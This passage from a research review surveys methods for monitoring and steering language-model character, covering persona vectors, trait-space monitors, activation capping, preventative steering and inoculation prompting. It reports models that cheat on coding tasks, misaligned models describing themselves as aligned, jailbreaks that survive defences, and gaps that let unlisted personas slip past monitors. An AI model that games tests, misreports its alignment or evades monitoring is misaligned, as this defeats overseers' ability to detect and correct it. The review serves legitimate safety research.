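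*Neural Transparency* (2025) partially replicates the monitoring result. For each trait, a language model wrote five sets of instructions for each of five levels of the trait. The persona scores rose roughly linearly with the requested level. This shows that the vectors can track how strongly explicit instructions call for a trait, which is probably easier than detecting a change that nobody asked for.

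Chen and colleagues also used the vectors on fine-tuned models. They found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moved a model along a vector and how much of the trait the model then displayed, according to *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026).

### Monitoring a model during fine-tuning

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that uses seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. They fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Every ten training steps, they gave each model 115 neutral prompts, averaged its activations, and measured how far the average had moved along each trait direction.

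Each model had its own statistical predictor, trained on runs with four datasets and tested on runs with three others. The predictor had to identify snapshots in which more than 6% of answers were misaligned. Of 468 snapshots, 217 were above that threshold.

| What the monitor measured | Dangerous snapshots missed | False alarms among safe snapshots |
|---|---|---|
| All seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
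| Main direction of movement only | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| An "evil" persona vector only | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

Monitoring seven traits unrelated to alignment, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of the dangerous snapshots, so the choice of traits mattered as well as their number.

The main direction of movement accounted for 78.6% of the variation between runs. It combined lower harmlessness and helpfulness with more power-seeking, so these traits seem to change together. However, two Llama runs at nearly the same position along this direction had misalignment rates of 4.0% and 29.2%, and their full trait profiles differed. If fine-tuning only shifted weight from the Assistant to a single villain persona, position along this direction should have been enough to predict both. A trait space explains the differences easily, while a mixture of personas needs more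 than one alternative to the Assistant.

Harmless training can also move a model a long way. Nghiem and colleagues trained models on either dangerous or sensible answers to the same questions about extreme sports. The sensible answers moved Llama 72% as far as the dangerous ones did, but the predicted misalignment was only 21% as high. A developer monitoring distance alone would have had trouble telling these runs apart.

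The monitor was better at confirming misbehaviour than at predicting it. Of 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm before the misalignment rate crossed 6% in only four. It did so at the same snapshot as the crossing in 16 runs, and later in the other four. It also needed recalibration for new conditions. A version calibrated on the smaller models missed every dangerous snapshot of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and recalibration reduced the share it missed to 16.4%. Even recalibration didn't make it reliable for models that were misaligned from the start.

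The monitor averages activations over its prompts, so its low error rates don't show that it would detect a persona present in 0.1% of conversations. The snapshots it was meant to flag misbehaved at least 6% of the time.

### Screening training data

Chen and colleagues also proposed using persona vectors to flag suspicious datasets before training. A developer runs the data through the original model and measures how strongly the data activates each trait direction.

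Villegas-Suarez and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. In mathematics, the model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst. The training data's scores for dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism also rose with its wrongness in all four subjects, so developers who checked those scores would have had some warning.

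The method failed in a more demanding test. For each of 12 facts about current events, the researchers prepared two datasets that asserted the same falsehood. A model wrote the first under instructions to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. The second described a coherent world in which the falsehood was true. The researchers removed the instructions before training, leaving only the questions and answers. The first dataset made the model more misaligned for 11 of the 12 facts.

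Both false datasets scored higher on persona vectors for hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness than matching truthful datasets. But the two false datasets scored about the same, so developers could not use the scores to tell which would do more damage. Two content filters did worse, flagging at most 2.2% of any false dataset, although they caught 76 to 99% of openly harmful medical and financial advice.

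The amount of misalignment depended on what the model still believed after training. The researchers used a probe to measure how much more strongly the model represented the real fact as true than the false one. Apart from one outlier, this measure's correlation with misalignment was 0.96 for the first kind of dataset. Persona selection offers a natural interpretation, because someone who asserts a falsehood is a liar only if they know it is false. The original model probably disbelieved both versions, which may be why measurements taken before training couldn't distinguish them. A developer could instead train on a small part of the data and check the model's beliefs afterwards.

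Screening can also raise false alarms. Vetter and colleagues found that training on the web documents that most strongly activate the features behind emergent misalignment doesn't reliably make a model misaligned. A high score is therefore a better reason to inspect a dataset than to delete it.

### One axis or a list of personas

The Assistant Axis reduces character to one number, which is convenient but limits what a monitor can detect. In the role-playing test from *The Assistant Axis*, a model's position on the axis correlated only moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with how often its next answer was harmful.

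Suppose that a conversation's position and harmfulness both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5. An alarm that flags the tenth of conversations furthest from the Assistant would catch only about a third of the most harmful tenth, though that is three times as many as flagging at random would catch. It would also flag many harmless characters, since "angel" and "demon" lie at similar distances from the Assistant but only the demon is especially harmful.

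The axis is more useful for ruling out danger, because models near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Developers could use it to set aside most conversations, then examine the rest with other measurements, such as an "evil" vector that might distinguish the angel from the demon.

A catalogue of named personas would tell the two apart at once if it included both. But a monitor that relies on the catalogue can miss a persona that isn't in it. Suppose the catalogue lists the careful and reckless advisers from before, and the monitor gives the careful one a weight of 0.9. Then a third, unlisted adviser takes over and recommends putting in half the savings every time. Both listed advisers give this answer 8% of the time, so Bayes' rule leaves their weights unchanged. The monitor will keep reporting that the careful adviser is probably speaking, however many such answers the model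 gives.

The monitor can alert developers that its list of personas is incomplete if it also checks how well those personas explain the replies. Either adviser would recommend half the savings ten times in a row only about once in 93 billion attempts. But this check can't identify the new persona.

Lists of traits have gaps too. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) applied the persona-vector method to 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. To find a trait's direction, the method needs examples in which the model displays that trait. gpt-oss-20b refused to produce any when its instructions contained the word "evil", so the standard method gave no "evil" vector for that model, though the researchers eventually obtained one from a fine-tuned variant. A model's safety training can therefore make it harder to build a monitor for the trait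 developers most want to watch.

Marks and colleagues are more optimistic about prepared lists of traits. If the Assistant draws on characters from human writing, its dangerous traits should be familiar, such as ambition, paranoia and resentment. Researchers could then prepare probes for them. Anthropic already monitors a list of traits, including deception, when it audits models before release.

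If a model has discrete personas, post-training for user engagement might teach it to switch to whichever persona keeps the current user talking. No single persona would have engagement as its goal, so checking each one separately would not reveal the problem. To detect it, developers would have to record which personas appear with which users and look for a pattern in the switching.

### Monitors that work under both pictures

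Developers can take some measurements without deciding in advance which personas or traits exist. Wang and colleagues repeated the first step of their search for misaligned persona features without a test of misalignment. They ranked features only by how much their activity had changed on the training data, and the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were among the top 100. This search works the same way whether the features represent whole personas or separate traits.

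The toxic persona feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks. This model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive. So the feature helped to reveal a different kind of misbehaviour from the one researchers had used to identify it.

Developers still have to work out which changes matter. Vetter and colleagues found that most of the features that changed had no obvious connection to alignment, and that the size of a feature's change didn't predict how strongly it affected behaviour. They also found that harmful fine-tuning weakened features for refusal and for the model's identity as an assistant, so developers should look for decreases as well as increases. Wang and colleagues add that their case was easy. They already knew what misbehaviour to look for, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow,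 whereas ordinary post-training changes much more at once.

Behavioural tests also work under both pictures, especially if developers record each reply's score with the conversation it came from. The same records can then show a small shift in the average score, a few extreme conversations, or a sudden change partway through a conversation.

### What self-report adds

Developers can easily ask a model about its own character, without access to its activations. An admission of being harmful deserves attention, but a claim to be aligned is much weaker evidence, because three of the six harmful models that Weckauff and colleagues trained from Qwen consistently described themselves as aligned. Suppose half of all harmful models and every safe model would call themselves aligned. A developer who thought a model had a 10% chance of being harmful should then lower that estimate only to about 5%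 after hearing the claim.

Models also rate their own replies inaccurately. The six models had mispredicted how harmful their answers would be, and showing them the actual answers improved their ratings only modestly. They made the same errors when rating other models' answers.

Written reasoning may be more useful, because developers can read it without asking the model a question. Before Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini for bad answers, it often referred to its role as ChatGPT while reasoning. Afterwards, it mentioned other characters more often, including "AntiGPT" and an "edgy persona". When a model names a new character, developers can consider adding it to their catalogue, but a model that keeps calling itself ChatGPT may still have changed.

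## Which ways of steering and training suit each picture?

To correct a problem that a monitor has found in the model's character, developers using the mixture picture would change a persona's weight, through instructions or training examples that count as evidence for one persona over another. On the trait-space picture, they would move the model to a better position or limit how far it can move from its current one. Most methods are explained in terms of one picture, but the other can usually explain why they work too.

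### Putting a floor under the Assistant

Ordinary steering adds the same amount to a model's activations whether or not the model needs correcting. Activation capping, introduced in *The Assistant Axis*, steps in only when the model has moved too far from the Assistant. It updates the activations $h$ at a given layer of the network as follows:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

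Here $v$ is the direction of the Assistant Axis, $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the projection (how far the activations $h$ lie along that direction), and $\tau$ is the lowest projection the developer will accept, so the "cap" is a lower limit.

Suppose $v$ has length 1 and the floor is 5. If the projection is 2, the difference from the floor is −3, and subtracting −3 times $v$ raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 6, the difference is positive, so the minimum is zero and the activations don't change. The method never changes the activations in directions perpendicular to $v$.

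The researchers tried several floors and settled on one close to the Assistant's average position. They had to cap several neighbouring layers at once to get a useful effect. The best results came from layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

With these settings, harmful replies to the 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%. Scores on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence hardly changed, and a few rose slightly. But the jailbreaks originally worked 65 to 89% of the time, so roughly 26 to 35% would still succeed. The researchers also chose the layers and the floor using the same tests, so the reduction may be a little smaller on new attacks.

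Capping also helped in the long conversations that had gone wrong. When the researchers replayed the messages of the distressed user who had grown attached to Llama, the capped model recognised the signs of a crisis and suggested contacting other people. But the user's messages were fixed, so the replay can't show how a real person would have responded to the better replies.

The researchers didn't test capping on frontier models or on models trained to reason at length. Because capping holds a model near its default character, it also can't help much if that default is harmful.

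### Could a capped model land between two personas?

If character is continuous, capping simply limits how far the model can move away from the Assistant. If personas are discrete, capping might leave the model at a position that no persona normally occupies.

Suppose the Assistant's projections cluster around 8 and a villain's around 2, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the rest of the network infers the persona from the projection $x$. If both personas are equally likely beforehand, the log-odds for the Assistant are

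$$\ell(x) = 6(x-5)$$

A floor of 5 would move the villain to the midpoint, where the log-odds are zero and the model would play the villain half the time. A floor of 6 would raise the Assistant's probability to 99.8%. So on the mixture picture, a small change in the floor could determine whether capping works. On the trait-space picture, the same change would make every reply slightly milder or slightly worse.

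In the actual experiment, the floor was near the Assistant's average, well past any midpoint. If the projection alone determined the persona, nearly every jailbreak should have failed, but more than 40% of the harmful replies remained. The harmful characters must therefore differ from the Assistant in ways that capping this axis doesn't correct, just as the angel and the demon differ in ways that this axis doesn't capture.

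In one replayed conversation, capping does seem to have left Qwen somewhere between the original villain and the plain Assistant. Qwen still accepted the role of an information broker, but it refused the unethical requests or offered legal alternatives. This honest broker could also be the Assistant playing a shallow role, as in the Voldemort example. To find out which, researchers could raise the floor in small steps and score each reply separately, to see whether the broker gradually becomes more honest or disappears at some point.

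### Adding the bad trait during training

Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed preventative steering together with persona vectors. Unlike capping, which developers apply while the model is running, this method is used during fine-tuning. Developers add the vector for an unwanted trait to the activations while the model trains on data that would otherwise teach it the trait. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training does less to build it into the weights. Developers remove the vector after training.

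To see why this could work on the trait-space picture, suppose a model scores 20 out of 100 for making things up and the training data would raise the score to 80. If the vector adds 60 during training, the model already matches the data and has nothing to learn about this trait. Removing the vector then returns the score to 20.

Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, tested the method on a harmless task, training Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts about events after its original training data ended. Such training may teach a model the new facts, but it may also teach it to state things it doesn't know. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%, but also made the model hallucinate more. Preventative steering returned hallucination to its original level and left accuracy at 79%. When the researchers instead fine-tuned normally and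 steered the finished model away from hallucination, accuracy fell to 37%.

They also used the method on medical data that contained no mistakes, and scores for sycophancy and hallucination fell from their usual levels to about zero. The same arithmetic explains the drop. If training on the data would normally produce a score of 20 and the vector has raised the score to 80, training has to lower it by 60, and that reduction remains after the vector is removed. The mixture picture also predicts the drop, because a correct answer is strong evidence against a careless persona that the vector has made more likely.

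### A vector that changes more than its trait

A model can score low on the unwanted trait and still have changed in other ways. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three small open models on data that encouraged either hallucination or sycophancy, and steered them preventatively at different strengths. Knowledge scores and coherence stayed almost the same, but the models' responses to harmful requests changed a great deal.

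| Model fine-tuned on hallucination data | Harmful requests that succeed without steering | Harmful requests that succeed with the strongest steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% |

The hallucination score stayed at 70% or higher in all three models. This counts against a mixture of just two personas, a careful one and a careless one, in which the careless one invents facts and also obeys harmful requests. In such a mixture, removing 93% of the harmful compliance in the larger Qwen model should have removed most of the hallucination too. The researchers ran each condition only once, but the gap is large and appears in every model.

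Much of the improvement may come from undoing damage, because training on the hallucination data had made the models far more likely to obey harmful requests. Llama obeyed 61% of them after this training, compared with 8% after training on sycophancy data.

Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects. In Llama, compliance rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on one set of harmful requests and fell from 8.5% to about 6.5% on another. In the larger Qwen model, compliance showed no overall change on one test and rose from 42% to 59% on another. A developer who ran only one of these tests could have judged the method safe or unsafe depending on which one they chose.

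Tang and colleagues also suppressed the hallucination trait much less than Chen and Arditi did. They steered a single layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered every layer, and the training data also differed.

### Asking for the bad behaviour

Inoculation prompting works like preventative steering, but with words instead of a vector. Developers add an instruction to the training data that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and leave it out when they use the model. Two groups developed the idea at about the same time, in papers both titled *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025; Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025).

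Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers to maths questions, all written in capital letters. When the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" preceded every training example, the model later answered ordinary requests in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish but not in capitals.

The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from training on insecure code, on examples of cheating at tasks, and even on unpopular tastes in art and music. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in each case. A similarly worded instruction that didn't mention the flaw in the code had no such effect.

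Wichers and colleagues tested whether a model could learn something useful from flawed data. They trained a Qwen base model on programs that passed the visible test by cheating but would fail on other inputs. With two of their four inoculation prompts, the model wrote more correct programs than it had before training, even though none of the training programs were correct. It had presumably learned to follow instructions and write valid code without learning to cheat.

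Anthropic has used the method on its own models. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in production training the method led to a 75 to 90% reduction in the emergent misalignment that follows from learning to cheat.

### Why inoculation fits selection, and why it also fits a dial

If training selected a persona, one would try inoculation. An answer the user asked for is weak evidence about the speaker, as with the insecure code for a security course. If both advisers would name the riskiest option on request, a reckless answer is equally likely from either and no longer favours the reckless adviser by 45 to 1. Tan and colleagues describe this as "explaining away" the apparent bad intent.

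They also showed that a name alone can keep a model from learning a trait as a general habit. They first trained a small Qwen model to write in capitals when the instruction was "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob". Next, they trained it on answers in capitalised Spanish with "You are Bob" in front. That instruction kept the model from learning Spanish as a general habit about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish did. "You are Alice" was less effective at preventing a general habit of writing in capitals. The result fits the mixture picture, but each character had only one distinctive trait, so the name may have been just another word for that trait.

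Wichers and colleagues offer an account that needs no personas. Let $T_0$ be how strongly the original model shows a trait on ordinary prompts, $T_s$ how strongly it shows the trait with the inoculation prompt, and $T^*$ how strongly the training data show it. After training with the prompt, the trait on ordinary prompts changes by

$$\Delta T = k\,(T^* - T_s)$$

where $k$ is the share of the change that carries over once the prompt is gone. Suppose $T_0$ is 20, $T^*$ is 80 and $k$ is 1. Without inoculation, $T_s$ is just $T_0$, so the trait rises by 60. A prompt that brings it up to 80 in advance leaves nothing to learn. A prompt that brings it up to 90 makes training push the other way, and the trait ends at 10, lower than it started.

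They checked this with GPT-4.1 mini on eight traits under four combinations of training data and prompt. They found that $k$ was generally close to 1 and slightly lower for the largest changes. In one case, the prompt raised the trait above its level in the data, and training lowered it, as the formula predicts. The formula also implies that the prompts that bring out a behaviour most strongly should protect against it best. Across four comparisons, the correlation between how strongly a prompt brought out the behaviour and how well it protected against it ranged from 0.57 to 0.90.

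In the same experiment, when the data were playful and brief, inoculating against brevity left nearly all the playfulness. But when the data were empathetic and playful, inoculating against playfulness also stopped the model from learning empathy. The researchers suggest that playful replies tend to be empathetic too, so the prompt had already supplied both traits. On the trait-space picture, the prompt moved the model along two correlated traits, while on the mixture picture it raised the weight of a persona that was both playful and empathetic.

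These measurements are averages over many replies, so they can't distinguish between the two accounts, but individual replies from a partly inoculated model might.

### What the instruction leaves behind

Inoculation often ties a behaviour to a cue rather than removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that inoculated models behaved well on the standard questions but became misaligned again when a prompt resembled the one from training. Harmless prompts of a similar form could trigger the misalignment, and so could prompts with the opposite meaning. Tan and colleagues had earlier found that the instruction "You write secure code" brought out misalignment in a model inoculated against insecure code.

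Other common remedies have the same weakness. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mix was insecure code. But when they asked for answers formatted as Python code, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. In another test, a fifth of the training data were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The model answered ordinary questions harmlessly but gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of messages about being bored on a fishing trip.

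Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the models have learned "conditional personas", which the mixture formula can easily express because a persona's weight may depend on the text. Strangely, though, a request for secure code brings out the saboteur. If the model used the prompt's meaning as evidence about the speaker, that request should have made the saboteur less likely. The model seems instead to have learned a crude association between the saboteur and the form of the training prompt.

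Even an invented word doesn't prevent this. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes an attempt to confine bad behaviour to prompts containing a quarantine token. Prompts that negated the instruction or replaced the token with English synonyms often still triggered the behaviour, though the effect's strength varied widely between training runs.

Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, found that a prompt's similarity in wording to the inoculation prompt only partly predicts whether it will bring the behaviour back. A prompt is more likely to do so if it puts the model into a similar internal state. This suggests distance in a continuous space, where the behaviour returns as the model approaches the state in which it learned the behaviour. But a persona's weight could also rise with the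 same similarity, so the finding is better evidence about when the behaviour returns than about whether it comes from a persona or a position in trait space.

In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, training on answers the model had written itself, or on answers that included reasoning, reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. This is mildly reassuring for developers who use reinforcement learning, since their models also learn from their own answers.

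### Training on personality traits

The personality training that Merzouk and colleagues published in July 2026 relies most openly on a trait space. Their hypothesis is that a model represents traits such as agreeableness in much the same place as its tendency to avoid harm, so that firmly fixing the traits will also protect against jailbreaks. The training described earlier is a contest between the model and an adversary:

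$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\; L\big(f_\theta(x)+\delta\big)$$

$f_\theta(x)$ is the activations of a model with weights $\theta$ given one of the unflattering statements $x$. The adversary finds the disturbance $\delta$, no larger than $\epsilon$, that most increases the loss $L$, which is high when the model agrees with the statement. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model disagrees despite the disturbance. Each round consists of 16 steps for the adversary and four for the model. Thirty rounds were enough for Qwen3-8B and took minutes on a single GPU.

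Like capping, this method is meant to limit how far the model can be pushed. But it builds the limit into the weights, and it guards against disturbances up to a certain size in any direction, not just along one axis.

One detail of the results doesn't fit the idea that the training simply strengthens good traits. Training the model to agree with statements such as "I love to help others" also made attacks fail, but it damaged the model's general abilities much more than training it to disagree with statements expressing bad traits. If both kinds of training strengthened the same traits, the results should have been similar. Merzouk and colleagues suspect that rejecting a bad trait suppresses one narrow direction, while endorsing a good one constrains many directions at once, but they haven't tested this.

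The second detail is which attacks still worked on Mistral 7B, the least safety-trained of the three models, after a short training run. Three automated attacks succeeded only 1 to 3% of the time, but two attacks that rephrase the request persuasively worked 17% and 25% of the time. Plain harmful requests worked 33% of the time, down from 79%. A better character should help most against openly harmful requests, but the training helped least there, so its effect looks more like resistance to disturbance than a change of character.

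The training instructions had included a sentence that allowed the model to decline a question, which might have taught it to refuse. The researchers ruled out this simpler explanation by removing the sentence and training Qwen again, after which only 4% of direct harmful requests succeeded.

### Why a working vector doesn't prove there is a dial

Persona vectors, capping and personality training all treat character as a position in a continuous trait space, and all work to some extent. Their success doesn't show that character is continuous, because steering can also be interpreted as changing a persona's prior odds, as in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*.

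On that reading, capping keeps the odds of the Assistant above a minimum. If each unit along the axis adds 2 to the log-odds, adding 3 units multiplies those odds by about 400. Preventative steering raises the villain's odds during training, so his answers are no longer surprising and learning them doesn't require raising his weight. Both methods would work in a model that contained only separate personas, provided that the activations represented their odds along a straight line.

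A steering vector's failure isn't decisive evidence either. The same study found that steering had no clear effect on one small model, phi-4-mini-instruct. That model might represent the personas in a way no straight line captures, it might not represent them at all, or the vector might have been a poor one.

### What each method costs

| Method | What the developer needs | Main known cost |
|---|---|---|
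| Activation capping | Access to activations whenever the model runs | Over 40% of harmful replies remain; possible loss of role-play |
| Preventative steering | A vector for the trait, and access to activations during training | Somewhat less learning; unpredictable changes in refusal |
| Inoculation prompting | An instruction that brings out the bad behaviour | The behaviour can return when a prompt resembles the instruction |
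| Personality training | A short list of statements, and access to activations during training | More refusals of harmless requests |

The harm to role-play is the least well measured, and none of the four tests used to check capping involves fiction. Requests to write in a particular voice can move a model away from the Assistant, so a floor near the Assistant's average may well interfere with novelists as well as attackers. A developer could set a lower floor for creative writing, but attackers often disguise jailbreaks as creative writing.

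Inoculation prompting takes the least effort to try, but it is also the easiest method to get wrong. Wichers and colleagues found that the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" protected a model against sycophancy far better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Inoculation also made two of the six models they tested more likely to misbehave when asked. In reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own training answers, an instruction to cheat can lead it to explore more ways of cheating.

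Inoculation prompting also depends on whether the model can produce the behaviour when asked. Riché and colleagues tested three cases in which it couldn't: a new cipher, hate speech that a safety-trained model refused to write, and a base model that didn't follow instructions reliably. Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods in these cases, while preventative steering succeeded in two of the three. This would make sense if an instruction can only elicit a persona that the model already has and will adopt.

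Their own alternative is to train a small adapter on the bad trait alone, attach it while the model learns the useful task, and then remove it. This worked in all three cases, and its simplest version left fewer and weaker accidental triggers than inoculation prompting. But across nine experiments, the methods that suppressed the bad trait most also tended to lose more of the good trait. The uncertainty was too large to say how much better the adapters are. Removing an unwanted concept from the activations during training, as Nadaf did with the reckless speaker, did worse on average than either adapters or preventative steering.

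### What a developer could do without choosing a picture

Removing bad examples from the training data makes sense under both pictures. So does adding good examples to the pretraining text, which led Tice and colleagues' models to make fewer misaligned choices. If some bad examples have to stay, perhaps because nobody can find them all, inoculation prompting and preventative steering both reduce what the model learns from them. Neither method depends on whether the model would otherwise have learned a bad persona or a bad trait.

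After steering or training a model, developers should test for the risks that each picture implies. If the model may have hidden personas, they should try prompts that resemble the training data in topic, format and wording, including prompts that ask for the opposite of the bad behaviour. If its traits may be correlated, they should measure refusal and several other traits as well as the target, on more than one set of questions.

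Capping can then be a final safeguard for models whose activations the developer controls. The safest way to choose the floor is to read individual replies at several settings rather than rely on an average score. The developer will also need to recheck the floor after any further fine-tuning, which can move the default character the floor was meant to protect.
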